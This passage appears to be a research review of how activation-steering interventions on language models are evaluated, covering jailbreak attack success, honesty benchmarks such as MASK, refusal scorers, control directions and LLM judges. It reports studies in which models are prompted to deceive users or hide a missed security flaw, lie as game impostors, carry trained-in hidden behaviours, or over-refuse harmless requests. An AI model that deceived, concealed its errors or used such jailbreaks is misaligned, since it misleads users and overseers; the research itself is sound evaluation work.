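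Studies disagree about whether protection works in practice. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, attack success on direct requests to Llama 3 8B was 5%, compared with 36% with the ordinary compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under the adaptive attack, it was 76%, compared with 93% with the ordinary vector and 73% without steering. Goyal and Daumé used similar examples and saw almost no benefit under attack. Xiong and colleagues tested only one model and one attack. Their protected vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%, so it may have been safe because it had little effect.

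### What the choice of attack and baseline decides

The result of a stress test depends on the attacks and harmful requests it includes. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the correlation between overlap and attack success was 0.15 under one of Li, Fastowski and colleagues' attacks and −0.94 under the other, so a study with only one attack could have found either almost no relationship or a strong negative one. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 13% of requests about fraud but only 0.1% of those about economic harm, and a vector that worked on one category was seldom much more likely to work on another. Passing a stress test therefore shows only that the model resisted those attacks on those requests. An evaluator who tuned the vector until the model passed would need new attacks to learn anything further.

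All four studies compare the steered model with the unsteered one, which is essential when the unsteered model already fails nearly half the time. None of them runs the same test on a prompted model. A developer who wants JSON can ask for it in the prompt, and that request might itself weaken refusal. If an instruction alone had raised Llama 2's attack success from 0% to 10%, most of the rise to 11.5% under steering would come from eliciting JSON by any method, rather than from steering in particular. The comparison could also favour steering, since a jailbreak text can override a written instruction. A fair comparison must match the two methods on how well they produce the intended behaviour, because an instruction too weak to have any effect would also leave refusal intact.

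### Choosing a related behaviour for sycophancy

The two experiments suggest a way to choose a related behaviour to test, although no formula identifies the right one. The evaluator can look for the crudest rule that would earn a good score on the target, then test a case where that rule gives the wrong answer. For over-refusal, the rule is to answer anything that looks harmless, which fails on a disguised harmful request. For faithfulness, the rule is to repeat whatever the passage contains, which fails when the passage is irrelevant.

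A model can score well on most sycophancy tests by never giving way to the user, so an evaluation should also check that it still accepts valid corrections. In the ordinary version of this test, the user points out an arithmetic mistake the model has made and shows the correct working. To test the behaviour under stress, the evaluator could have the user make three false corrections before the valid one. A model that weighs each claim should accept only the valid correction, while one that has merely become stubborn will reject all four.

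Suppose this test produced the following shares of valid corrections accepted (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Ordinary conversation | After three false corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90% | 80% |
| Steered against sycophancy | 88% | 50% |
| Instructed not to flatter | 87% | 54% |

Steering would lower the score by two points in the ordinary test and by 30 in the stress test. But the instruction would lower the stress-test score by 26 points, so if both methods reduced sycophancy equally, most of the damage would come from the goal of reducing sycophancy and little from editing activations. With 200 conversations per cell, a fall from 80% to 70% would be a little over two standard errors, which is about the smallest difference worth interpreting. The evaluator should also record how many false corrections each model accepts, since a model that agrees with everything would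 score 100% in both columns.

Refusal also belongs on the list. In Li, Fastowski and colleagues' audit, adding the sycophancy vector generally made models easier to jailbreak, and subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect on attack success to adding it. Steering against sycophancy may therefore make a model harder to jailbreak but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. They measured false refusals for only two vectors, neither of them sycophancy, and the one that made models more resistant to jailbreaks also sharply increased false refusals. An evaluator who found that a less sycophantic model was safer under attack would therefore need to check whether it still answered harmless questions, such as the one about the prop knife.

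## Whether the primary score measures the property it is named for

Every kind of evaluation relies on a primary metric to show that an intervention worked, but a good score can mislead in two ways. First, the metric may not measure the property it is named for. An "honesty" score, for example, may rise because the model gets more facts right. Second, the metric may be sound, but the steering vector may have changed the score in an unintended way, such as by making the model contradict everyone. An evaluator can check for the first problem by comparing the score with a definition of the property and with human judgement, and for the second by comparing the steering vector with other directions.

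### Honesty and accuracy

The founding studies measured honesty or truthfulness with TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the test, cautions that a high score does not imply truthfulness in specialised fields. Some steering researchers still depend on the test. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still uses Li and colleagues' product of truth and informativeness as its main truthfulness score, on a subset of 81 questions from which the steering vector also had to come.

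*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests mostly measure accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes is false and intends the reader to accept as true. For example, a model might give the correct 2020 US poverty rate, 11.4%, when asked neutrally, but write 4% in a politician's press release. That model is accurate but dishonest. If it had given 9% both times, it would have been wrong without lying. TruthfulQA cannot distinguish honesty from accuracy because it asks each question once and compares the answer with the truth.

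MASK asks about the same fact under different conditions:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement.
2. Three neutral prompts ask for the fact directly. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent. Ren and colleagues treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.
3. An LLM judge extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A mismatch between the statement and the belief is a lie, and a mismatch between the belief and the truth is an inaccuracy.

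The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure, which include requests to fabricate statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier false statement.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). An evaluator who used accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have tended to rank less honest models higher.

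MASK's score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples on which the model lies. Evasive replies and cases in which the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies. Steering can therefore raise the score by making the model evasive, a loophole that Li and colleagues' product closed on TruthfulQA. A model that lies on 50 of 100 prompts scores 50%. If steering made it evade 30 of those 50, it would score 80% without telling the truth any more often. Steering that made the model's beliefs inconsistent would also raise the score. Ren and colleagues report honest, evasive and lying answers separately for the models they tested, and an evaluation of steering needs the same breakdown.

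MASK also misses some deception, including lies of omission. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog note that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that MASK tracks a single proposition per example, so a model that lies about something else can pass as honest. According to the paper, this problem is less serious when comparing how often models lie, which is how an evaluator would use MASK on a steered and an unsteered model. The comparison still fails if steering makes the model lie about another proposition instead of the tracked one.

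The automatic pipeline agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially if steering changes the style of the answers in ways that affect the judge.

### Refusal phrases and harmful content

Scores for refusal have a similar problem. Researchers usually measure refusal to learn whether the model gave dangerous help, but a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" measures only whether the model declined. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* pairs phrase matching with a harmfulness rating because phrase matching does not show whether the text is coherent or harmful. This matters especially for steering, since an edit can reduce the model's output to gibberish, which the program counts as compliance because it contains no refusal phrases.

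In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same outputs to measure how much the choice of evaluator matters. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. Phrase matching classes this response as a successful attack.

One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to requests with an adversarial suffix, and judged 48 of them (4.6%) to be successful attacks. Four of the evaluators compared with those labels as follows:

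| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | Extra successes counted | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's total was fairly close to the human total, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes. Most of the responses it wrongly counted as successes on Llama 3 were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator is counting the right answers. The errors also affected which model appeared more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference.

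One person assigned the human labels using one written rule, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than as the truth. The rule's standard depended on the request, so instructions for making a weapon counted even if they would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another reasonable annotator might have chosen different standards.

Wan and colleagues also tested an activation edit that removes the refusal direction. All eight evaluators scored it as far more effective than the suffix attack, but the gap on Llama 3 ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator. The choice of evaluator is thus unlikely to hide the effect of an edit that eliminates refusal. But steering towards other goals often has side effects of only a few points, about the size of the disagreements in the table.

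A badly built harm score can fall after a successful attack. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a score that counts words such as "harm", "illegal" and "address". A polite refusal containing all three scores 30, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words score 0.

Phrase matching remains useful when refusal itself is the target. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reduces false refusals by removing a vector, and a manual check found that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless requests. On harmful requests, its results differed slightly from human labels, so the main safety results use a trained classifier instead.

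### Steering for honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested an honesty vector on several measures at once. They used two larger models than most steering studies do, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and tried to correct two kinds of misbehaviour (threat models), both of which they induced with malicious system prompts:

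- **Dishonesty.** The prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect. The affected user then asks what happened. Leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest, so this test covers the omissions that MASK ignores.
- **Dismissiveness.** The prompt makes the model cold towards users in distress.

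For each behaviour, they trained a classifier on the activations from 50 scenarios with good and bad answers. The classifier supplies a unit direction d and a boundary m. A token's level along the direction is ρ = h · d, and levels below m count as misaligned. Unlike uniform steering, which changes every token, the two new methods change only the tokens below the boundary:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves each such token to a fixed level s: h′ = h + (s − ρ)d.
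- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)d. With α = 1, this is a reflection across the boundary.

If the boundary is at 0, three tokens would move as follows:

| Starting level | Uniform, adding 2 | StTP, s = 5 | StMP, α = 1 | StMP, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

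The middle row shows the main difference. A token just below the boundary hardly needs correcting, and StMP hardly changes it, but StTP moves it all the way to the target. For honesty, the best setting put that target 36 standard deviations above the average of the honest answers.

These are the results of honesty steering on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Honesty under the malicious prompt (0–100) | MASK | MMLU | Crewmates' win rate |
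|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 49% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% | – |
| StTP | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% | 95% |
| StMP | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% | 80% |

The model scored 93 on the first test with an honest system prompt and no steering. The last column comes from *Among Us*, a game in which impostors have to lie to the other players, the crewmates, to avoid discovery. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors.

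StTP has the best score on every measure of honesty and the worst MMLU score, about 16 points below the unsteered model. StTP and uniform steering lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations rated by an LLM judge, while StMP scored close to the unsteered model. Herbster and colleagues found that tokens from ordinary exam questions lie near or below Llama's honesty boundary, so StTP makes large edits to text that doesn't need editing. On Qwen, StTP lowered MMLU by at most 0.6 points and raised MASK from 63.2% to 78.4%, so the honesty gain does not depend on the loss of ability.

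StTP measurably reduces Llama's ability, so the crewmates' extra wins may not all come from honesty. An impostor that has become worse at reasoning or at following the game will also lose more often. Herbster and colleagues credit the wins to honesty on the grounds that neither StTP nor StMP causes a measurable loss of ability. The rise to 80% with StMP, which lowered the MMLU score by about three points, is better evidence of honesty than the rise to 95% with StTP. The win rate also improved on Qwen.

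### What a malicious prompt can stand in for

Herbster and colleagues use malicious system prompts as a proxy for general misalignment. This gives them two clear reference points, the model's behaviour under a good prompt and under a malicious one, so they can measure how much of the gap steering closes. But a model that follows an instruction to deceive may differ internally from one that deceives without being told to, and the steering vector might mainly weaken the instruction's effect.

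Their own results give this worry some support. The scores in the table come from steering every token, including those in the system prompt. Honesty was 62 to 77 with this method, but 38 to 42 when they steered only the answer's tokens. Herbster and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt's activations reduces its influence before the model starts to write. If so, part of the measured honesty comes from the model disobeying a particular instruction. MASK has the same ambiguity, since its pressure to lie also comes from prompts.

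They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated tasks (emergent misalignment). The honesty vector, taken from the original model, raised the fine-tuned model's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% with StTP, above the original model's 56.3%. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7 to 24.2, compared with zero for the original model. An evaluator who looked only at MASK would have concluded that steering had more than repaired the model.

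In another experiment, an investigator program tried to uncover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. It succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases with the honesty vector and 42 to 44% without steering. This improvement is useful for auditing whatever the explanation. Whether it shows that the models became more *honest* depends on what they believed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that models trained to deceive often don't hold the belief they supposedly contradict. In the seven families of such models it covers, most showed only limited evidence of that belief. A model trained to claim that the sky is green, for example, may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex.

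### Matching the disturbance

Even a perfect score for honesty or sycophancy cannot show that the intended concept caused the change. A steering vector might work because any disturbance to the activations would have the same effect, or because its training examples shared some other feature. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, as in Kelkar and colleagues' sycophancy tests. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that this control is weaker than it appears.

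One weakness is the matching by length. A model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. For a small vector of unit direction v and strength c, the KL divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Suppose the model has two dimensions and vᵀFv is 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. At c = 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.08 along the first dimension and 0.005 along the second, a sixteenfold difference. A random vector along the second dimension would have little effect because it barely changes the next-token probabilities, and the steering vector would look specific by comparison.

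Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of every direction, without consulting the behaviour score, until the KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. Any remaining difference in effect then reflects the vector's direction rather than the strength of the intervention. The match holds only for the prompts they used and the 16 tokens over which they measured it.

### Three families of comparison directions

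Luo and colleagues used this procedure to test a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy on layer 28 of Qwen 3 14B. They preregistered the tests, fixing the hypotheses and thresholds before they saw the results. The vector raised the log-odds of the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families:

- *Random* directions point anywhere in the activation space.
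- *Subspace* directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomized* directions come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin flip decides for each pair which answer counts as sycophantic.

The sign-randomized family was meant to be the strictest control, because it keeps everything about the construction except the labels. The results were:

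| Family | Directions at least as effective | Adjusted p-value | Passes at 0.01 | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | yes | 0% |
| Subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | yes | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | no | 25.3% |

The p-value is (1 + the number of directions at least as effective as the vector) / 321, with a correction for making three comparisons. The vector narrowly failed against the sign-randomized family and would have passed if two of the four directions had been slightly weaker.

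The last column explains much of the failure. Sign-randomized directions are supposed to lack the concept, but a quarter of them pointed substantially the same way as the real vector. For example, suppose three pairs have differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), so the real vector is their average, (2, 0). Reversing the second difference gives (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (2, 0), which average to (0.67, 0.67). This vector is much shorter, but its cosine with the real vector is still 0.71, and matching by KL divergence restores its strength. Adding more pairs does not necessarily help, because the components parallel and perpendicular to the real vector shrink at the same rate.

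All four directions that beat the vector had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it, so their success isn't evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well. Luo and colleagues still keep the preregistered verdict, because the p-value is valid if the labels within each pair are exchangeable (equally likely to be in either order when the concept has no effect). The claim of specificity remains unproven because the test could not distinguish the vector from directions so similar to it.

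Beating random directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions hardly overlap with the vector (their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014). It shows that direction matters, as does reversing the vector, which changed the score by −3.90. Neither result shows that this particular direction is special. Random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.30 with the vector produced 73%. These percentages describe one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool families that differ in other ways.

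A second preregistered test asked whether the benefit reached the worst-affected questions. Luo and colleagues measured this by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. It was −1.50, so steering made at least seven answers more sycophantic. The vector beat none of the three families on this measure. They had not established how large an effect the test could detect, and they treat the failure as a lack of proof. The complete procedure can be passed, since a vector that switches the output from English to French passed it on both models they tried.

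### Correcting users or contradicting them

In the examples that produced the vector, every desired answer began with "No" and every undesired one with "Yes", so the vector might represent disagreement instead. Buchan's results on true statements also raise this possibility, and none of the three families could rule it out.

Luo and colleagues tested steering against sycophancy on 64 science facts. For each fact, the user asserted something false in one prompt and the truth in a mirrored prompt. They scored Qwen 3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite in two ways, by the probability of complete answer choices and by the probability of correct and incorrect continuations. For both models and both scoring methods, steering raised the correction score when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of these four combinations, it also lowered the score when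 the user was right. A vector that makes the model oppose whatever the user believes would produce this pattern.

The exception was Qwen on answer choices, where only the score improved. Its accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%. On a separate set of 1,024 factual claims, accuracy did not transfer on any of three models.

When people rated written answers about the same 64 facts, the models' ranking reversed. With steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, and did not get worse with users who were right. Qwen improved by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. The written answers are the more relevant measure for users, but with only 64 facts, even DeepSeek's gain is imprecise, and its lower confidence bound is about 5 points.

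### Why agreement between judges is not validity

Luo and colleagues used human ratings for that result because their automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B, failed its calibration. Three people rated 1,368 answers, and the judge had to reach a macro-F1 of 0.80 against their consensus. F1 is high for a category when the judge finds most of the answers that belong in it and wrongly includes few others. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores with equal weight for each category, which matters when one category is much larger than the rest. The raters classed 1,141 of the answers as factually correct, 146 as false, 34 as mixed and 47 as unresolved. A judge that called every answer correct would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 over these four categories would be about 0.23.

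The Gemma judge reached 0.405 on these categories and 0.562 over everything the human raters scored. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.80 for the overall figure in advance, and they kept the judge's 246,528 labels out of their confirmatory tests. The human raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, so ambiguous answers do not explain the judge's failure.

This can be reconciled with the cross-effect study, in which Ong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between two judges from different model families. They compared one judge with another, while Luo and colleagues compared a judge with people. Two judges can agree because both score empathy accurately, or because both give long, elaborate answers higher empathy scores than they deserve. In the second case, steering that lengthened the answers would appear to increase empathy, and a second judge would give the same inflated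 scores. Ong and colleagues checked this explanation and found that length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects, but other shared errors are harder to anticipate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, and that the overlap is larger between more accurate models and between those from the same developer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another more than three human annotators did, but their judgments followed a shared pattern that differed from the human consensus. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, even when one judge was a different kind of model.

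Pooling scores across models or behaviours can also inflate a correlation. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy attachment to chatbots, two judges' scores correlated at 0.80 across all the models tested but only at 0.47 on average within a single model. Judges can agree that one model behaves worse than another and still disagree about which of its answers are worse. Ong and colleagues' 0.93 is also a pooled figure, covering 34,840 scores on many behaviours, so agreement on any one behaviour could be lower. In their small human check, the correlation between the judge and the rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 depending on the behaviour. An LLM had drafted the human ratings before the rater corrected them, which may have inflated the agreement.

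Low agreement between judges on single answers does not always invalidate a comparison of methods. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges gave the main steering method almost identical average gains, 15.25% and 15.42%, although their agreement on individual comparisons was weak (0.38, where 1 is perfect). Averaging cancels out random errors but not errors that both judges share, so both averages could still be wrong.

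An evaluator can reduce this risk by adding a measure that needs no judge. Herbster and colleagues checked their judge's scores with a tournament of paired answers, but the same judge decided the winners. They also ran a more independent check, measuring how similar the steered answers were to the honest model's. On Llama, the similarity peaked at about the layer that the judge had scored best.

How well judges match people also depends on the property. AxBench's judge correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters correlated with one another (0.57), though this is only moderate agreement. Yang and colleagues cite these figures in defence of using the same scheme. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between judges and people on individual answers was 0.60 for guardedness but 0.14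 for deference. Deference is close to sycophancy, so an evaluator of a sycophancy vector should compare the judge with human labels for sycophancy itself. The comparison should cover both steered and unsteered answers and include enough cases in which the user is right.

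## At what steering strength methods should be compared

Two studies can rank the same methods differently on the same valid metric if they use different steering strengths. Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour and more damage, so each method has a range of possible results. Using the same numerical strength for every method doesn't make the comparison fair, because a strength of 1 can be large for one vector and negligible for another.

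Researchers have tried four rules for choosing the strengths at which to compare methods. Some researchers measure each method's results across its whole range of strengths, while others calibrate one strength per method and use it for every test. Others adjust the strengths until all methods produce equally coherent text, or until they all change the model's next-token probabilities by the same KL divergence.

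### How the strength can reverse a ranking

Besides the trait scores at prompting's level of coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte report scores at a coherence of 80 out of 100, a lower standard that lets the experimenter steer harder. For two of their models, the results were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompting's coherence | Qwen 2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Qwen 2.5 7B, prompting's coherence |
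|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained on the likelihood of the desired text | 88.4 | 44.0 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Imitation, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

The coherence level at which methods are compared can change their ranking, even when every score is reported accurately. At a coherence of 80, single-layer imitation has a higher trait score than prompting on both models. At prompting's own coherence, its trait score is lower than prompting's by 21 points on Llama and 11 on Qwen. The order of the steering methods also changes on Qwen, where the difference of means scores five points above the trained vector at a coherence of 80 but 17 points below it at prompting's coherence.

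The higher standard is fairer for comparing steering with prompting, because at a coherence of 80 the steered answers are less coherent than the prompted ones. To estimate the trait score at a target coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for two strengths whose coherence lay just above and just below the target, then interpolated. Suppose one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and a slightly larger one gives a coherence of 78 and a trait score of 75. A coherence of 80 lies two-thirds of the way from 84 to 78, so the estimated trait score is 60 + ⅔ × 15 = 70.

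Without this matching, two methods can follow instructions about equally well while one writes much less coherent text. This happened in their tests on IFEval, the set of checkable format instructions, where they set the strength of all their own methods to 1. On Gemma 2 9B, two versions of all-layer imitation followed 71.9% and 71.3% of the instructions, but the first scored 82.3 on coherence and the second 95.1.

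Comparing methods at equal coherence controls for only one side effect, so it favours a method that damages knowledge but keeps the text fluent. Matching by KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues did for their sycophancy vector, instead equalises how far each method shifts the output probabilities. This is good for testing whether a direction is special, but it is a poor way to choose a method for users, who care more about what changed in the answers than about the size of that shift.

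### Tracing the whole range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study that varied steering strength systematically. The researchers turned 29 internal features of Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias, up and down by different amounts, and measured bias with BBQ and general ability with tests such as MMLU. They found a range of strengths in which steering changed the model's answers with little loss of ability, and one feature associated with neutrality reduced bias along nine social dimensions without harming the text. But steering a feature could also affect topics unrelated to it, so a strength that barely lowers test scores may still change other social judgements.

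Yang and colleagues extended this approach to many methods with SteerScope, an evaluation suite built on AxBench's 500 concepts. It compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen of them edit activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. SteerScope has fifteen metrics:

| What it measures | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | How clearly the answer expresses the concept |
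| Language quality | Fluency |
| Abilities | MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (easiest level), IFEval, relevance to the instruction |
| Safety and reliability | Attack success and false refusals on JailbreakBench, two bias scores from BBQ, TruthfulQA |
| Transfer | Share of the effect that remains in other languages |
| Dependence on examples | Share of the effect that remains with fewer examples, and variation between samples of examples |

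The eleven metrics in the middle three rows count as side effects. Yang and colleagues tested most of the activation methods at 14 strengths each. The scales differ greatly between methods, from 0.2–5 for the difference of means to 10–1,100 for one of the nonlinear methods. For every setting, they plotted the average deterioration in the side-effect metrics against the expression of the concept. One method is clearly better than another if it produces stronger expression of the concept and less deterioration.

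By this standard, no activation method beat the main prompting baseline on either model. Every setting that expressed the concept more clearly than the prompt also had more side effects on average. This includes all-layer imitation, which had scored higher than prompting on AxBench. At the strength with its best AxBench score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but the side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively. The conclusion held under nearly all the alternative metric weightings that Yang and colleagues tried.

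This result is more convincing because most activation methods had 14 chances to beat a single prompt, so random variation should have helped them. But the researchers applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger, and some methods might have done better at another layer. The prompt also didn't beat all-layer imitation outright, since it never reached the same level of concept expression.

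Vectors computed directly from activations, such as the difference of means, generally had worse trade-offs than methods trained on examples of the desired text. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because only the trained methods get feedback about their effect on the answer.

### A prompt also has a strength

SteerScope's second prompting baseline shows that wording can do some of the work of a strength setting. The main baseline, taken from AxBench, is an instruction tailored to each concept. The simpler one inserts the concept into a fixed sentence, which orders the model to include it even if the result makes no sense. On Gemma 2 9B, with 50 concepts and English requests, the scores changed as follows (each is out of 2):

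| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Imitation, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The fixed prompt has a stronger effect than the tailored one. It expresses the concept about as strongly as all-layer imitation does but reduces relevance more than twice as much, though the steered answers are somewhat less fluent. A user who wanted this much of the concept might reasonably choose steering over the fixed prompt. The tailored prompt is the right baseline for someone who wants a moderate effect with little loss of quality.

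Comparing a full steering curve with a single instruction therefore tests prompting at only one strength. Testing several instructions, from a mild request to a strict order, would give prompting a rough curve of its own. This takes little extra work and would show whether steering can reach any combination of effect and damage that prompting cannot.

### What weak steering can improve

At low strengths, some of SteerScope's activation methods scored better on off-target tests than the unsteered model did. To test whether any slight disturbance would help, for instance by disrupting a bad habit on multiple-choice questions, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the smaller model. For some methods, the MMLU gain disappeared or turned into a loss, so the direction mattered there. The researchers attribute the gains to entanglement between the inserted concept and the ability being tested.

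The same vector might therefore improve general knowledge at a weak setting and destroy it at a strong one, so evaluators who each tried only one of these settings could report opposite effects and both be right.

### One strength in several languages

For each method, Yang and colleagues also fixed the strength that gave the best combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency. They then tested it on translated requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, with English before the arrow and the average of the other four languages after it:

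| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share of combined gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| Imitation, all layers | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
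| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

(HyperSteer and FLAS use an additional network that generates the edit from a description of the concept.)

Most methods inserted the concept about as well in the other languages as in English, but damaged the answer more. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more. FLAS was an exception because its main effect also fell by more than half. A developer who checked only whether the target behaviour still appeared in the other languages would have missed most of the problem.

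The difference of means did better on the larger model, where it kept 88% of its combined gain. But for 14 of the 15 methods compared on that model, relevance fell further in the other languages. Yang and colleagues did not tune the strength separately for each language, so a weaker setting might have prevented some of that loss.

They used the same fixed strengths to measure how much each method depends on its training examples. The difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples, whereas all-layer imitation needed more. But the remaining effect could still be small. With 24 examples instead of the full 144 on Gemma 2 2B, the difference of means raised the combined score by 0.03 on average, and choosing a different 24 examples typically changed the result by 0.04. At that strength and with so little data, the choice of examples affects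 the score more than the method does.

### Fixing one strength in advance

A company that deploys a steered model is unlikely to retune it for every prompt. This is the argument for calibrating one strength per method and then leaving it alone, the rule adopted by Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They tested four kinds of steering vector on eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, using multiple-choice questions. The procedure is:

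1. Set aside part of each dataset for calibration.
2. At every candidate strength, measure the average probability that the model gives to the target answer, and summarise the datasets by a fixed quantile.
3. Choose the strength with the highest result. If several are nearly tied, prefer one whose neighbours also do well over an isolated peak.
4. Keep this strength for every later test.

The calibrated strength was 1 for Panickssery and colleagues' difference-of-means method on all four of the main models, and usually 20 for the other three methods. Each method then has to pass three gates:

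| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15 from the unsteered model. Accuracy rises by at least five points, and the variance score is at most 0.020. |
| Ability | Average accuracy on reading, knowledge and language tests falls by no more than two points. |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the target answer's probability remains under the worst change to the prompt. |

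The changes to the prompt include assigning the model a role, labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Ding and colleagues combined all the tests for refusal, using two of the methods on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the gate for control, so none passed all three gates. The difference of means always passed the gate for ability, while a vector from a linear probe always failed it. Only the difference of means on Gemma 7B passed the gate for robustness.

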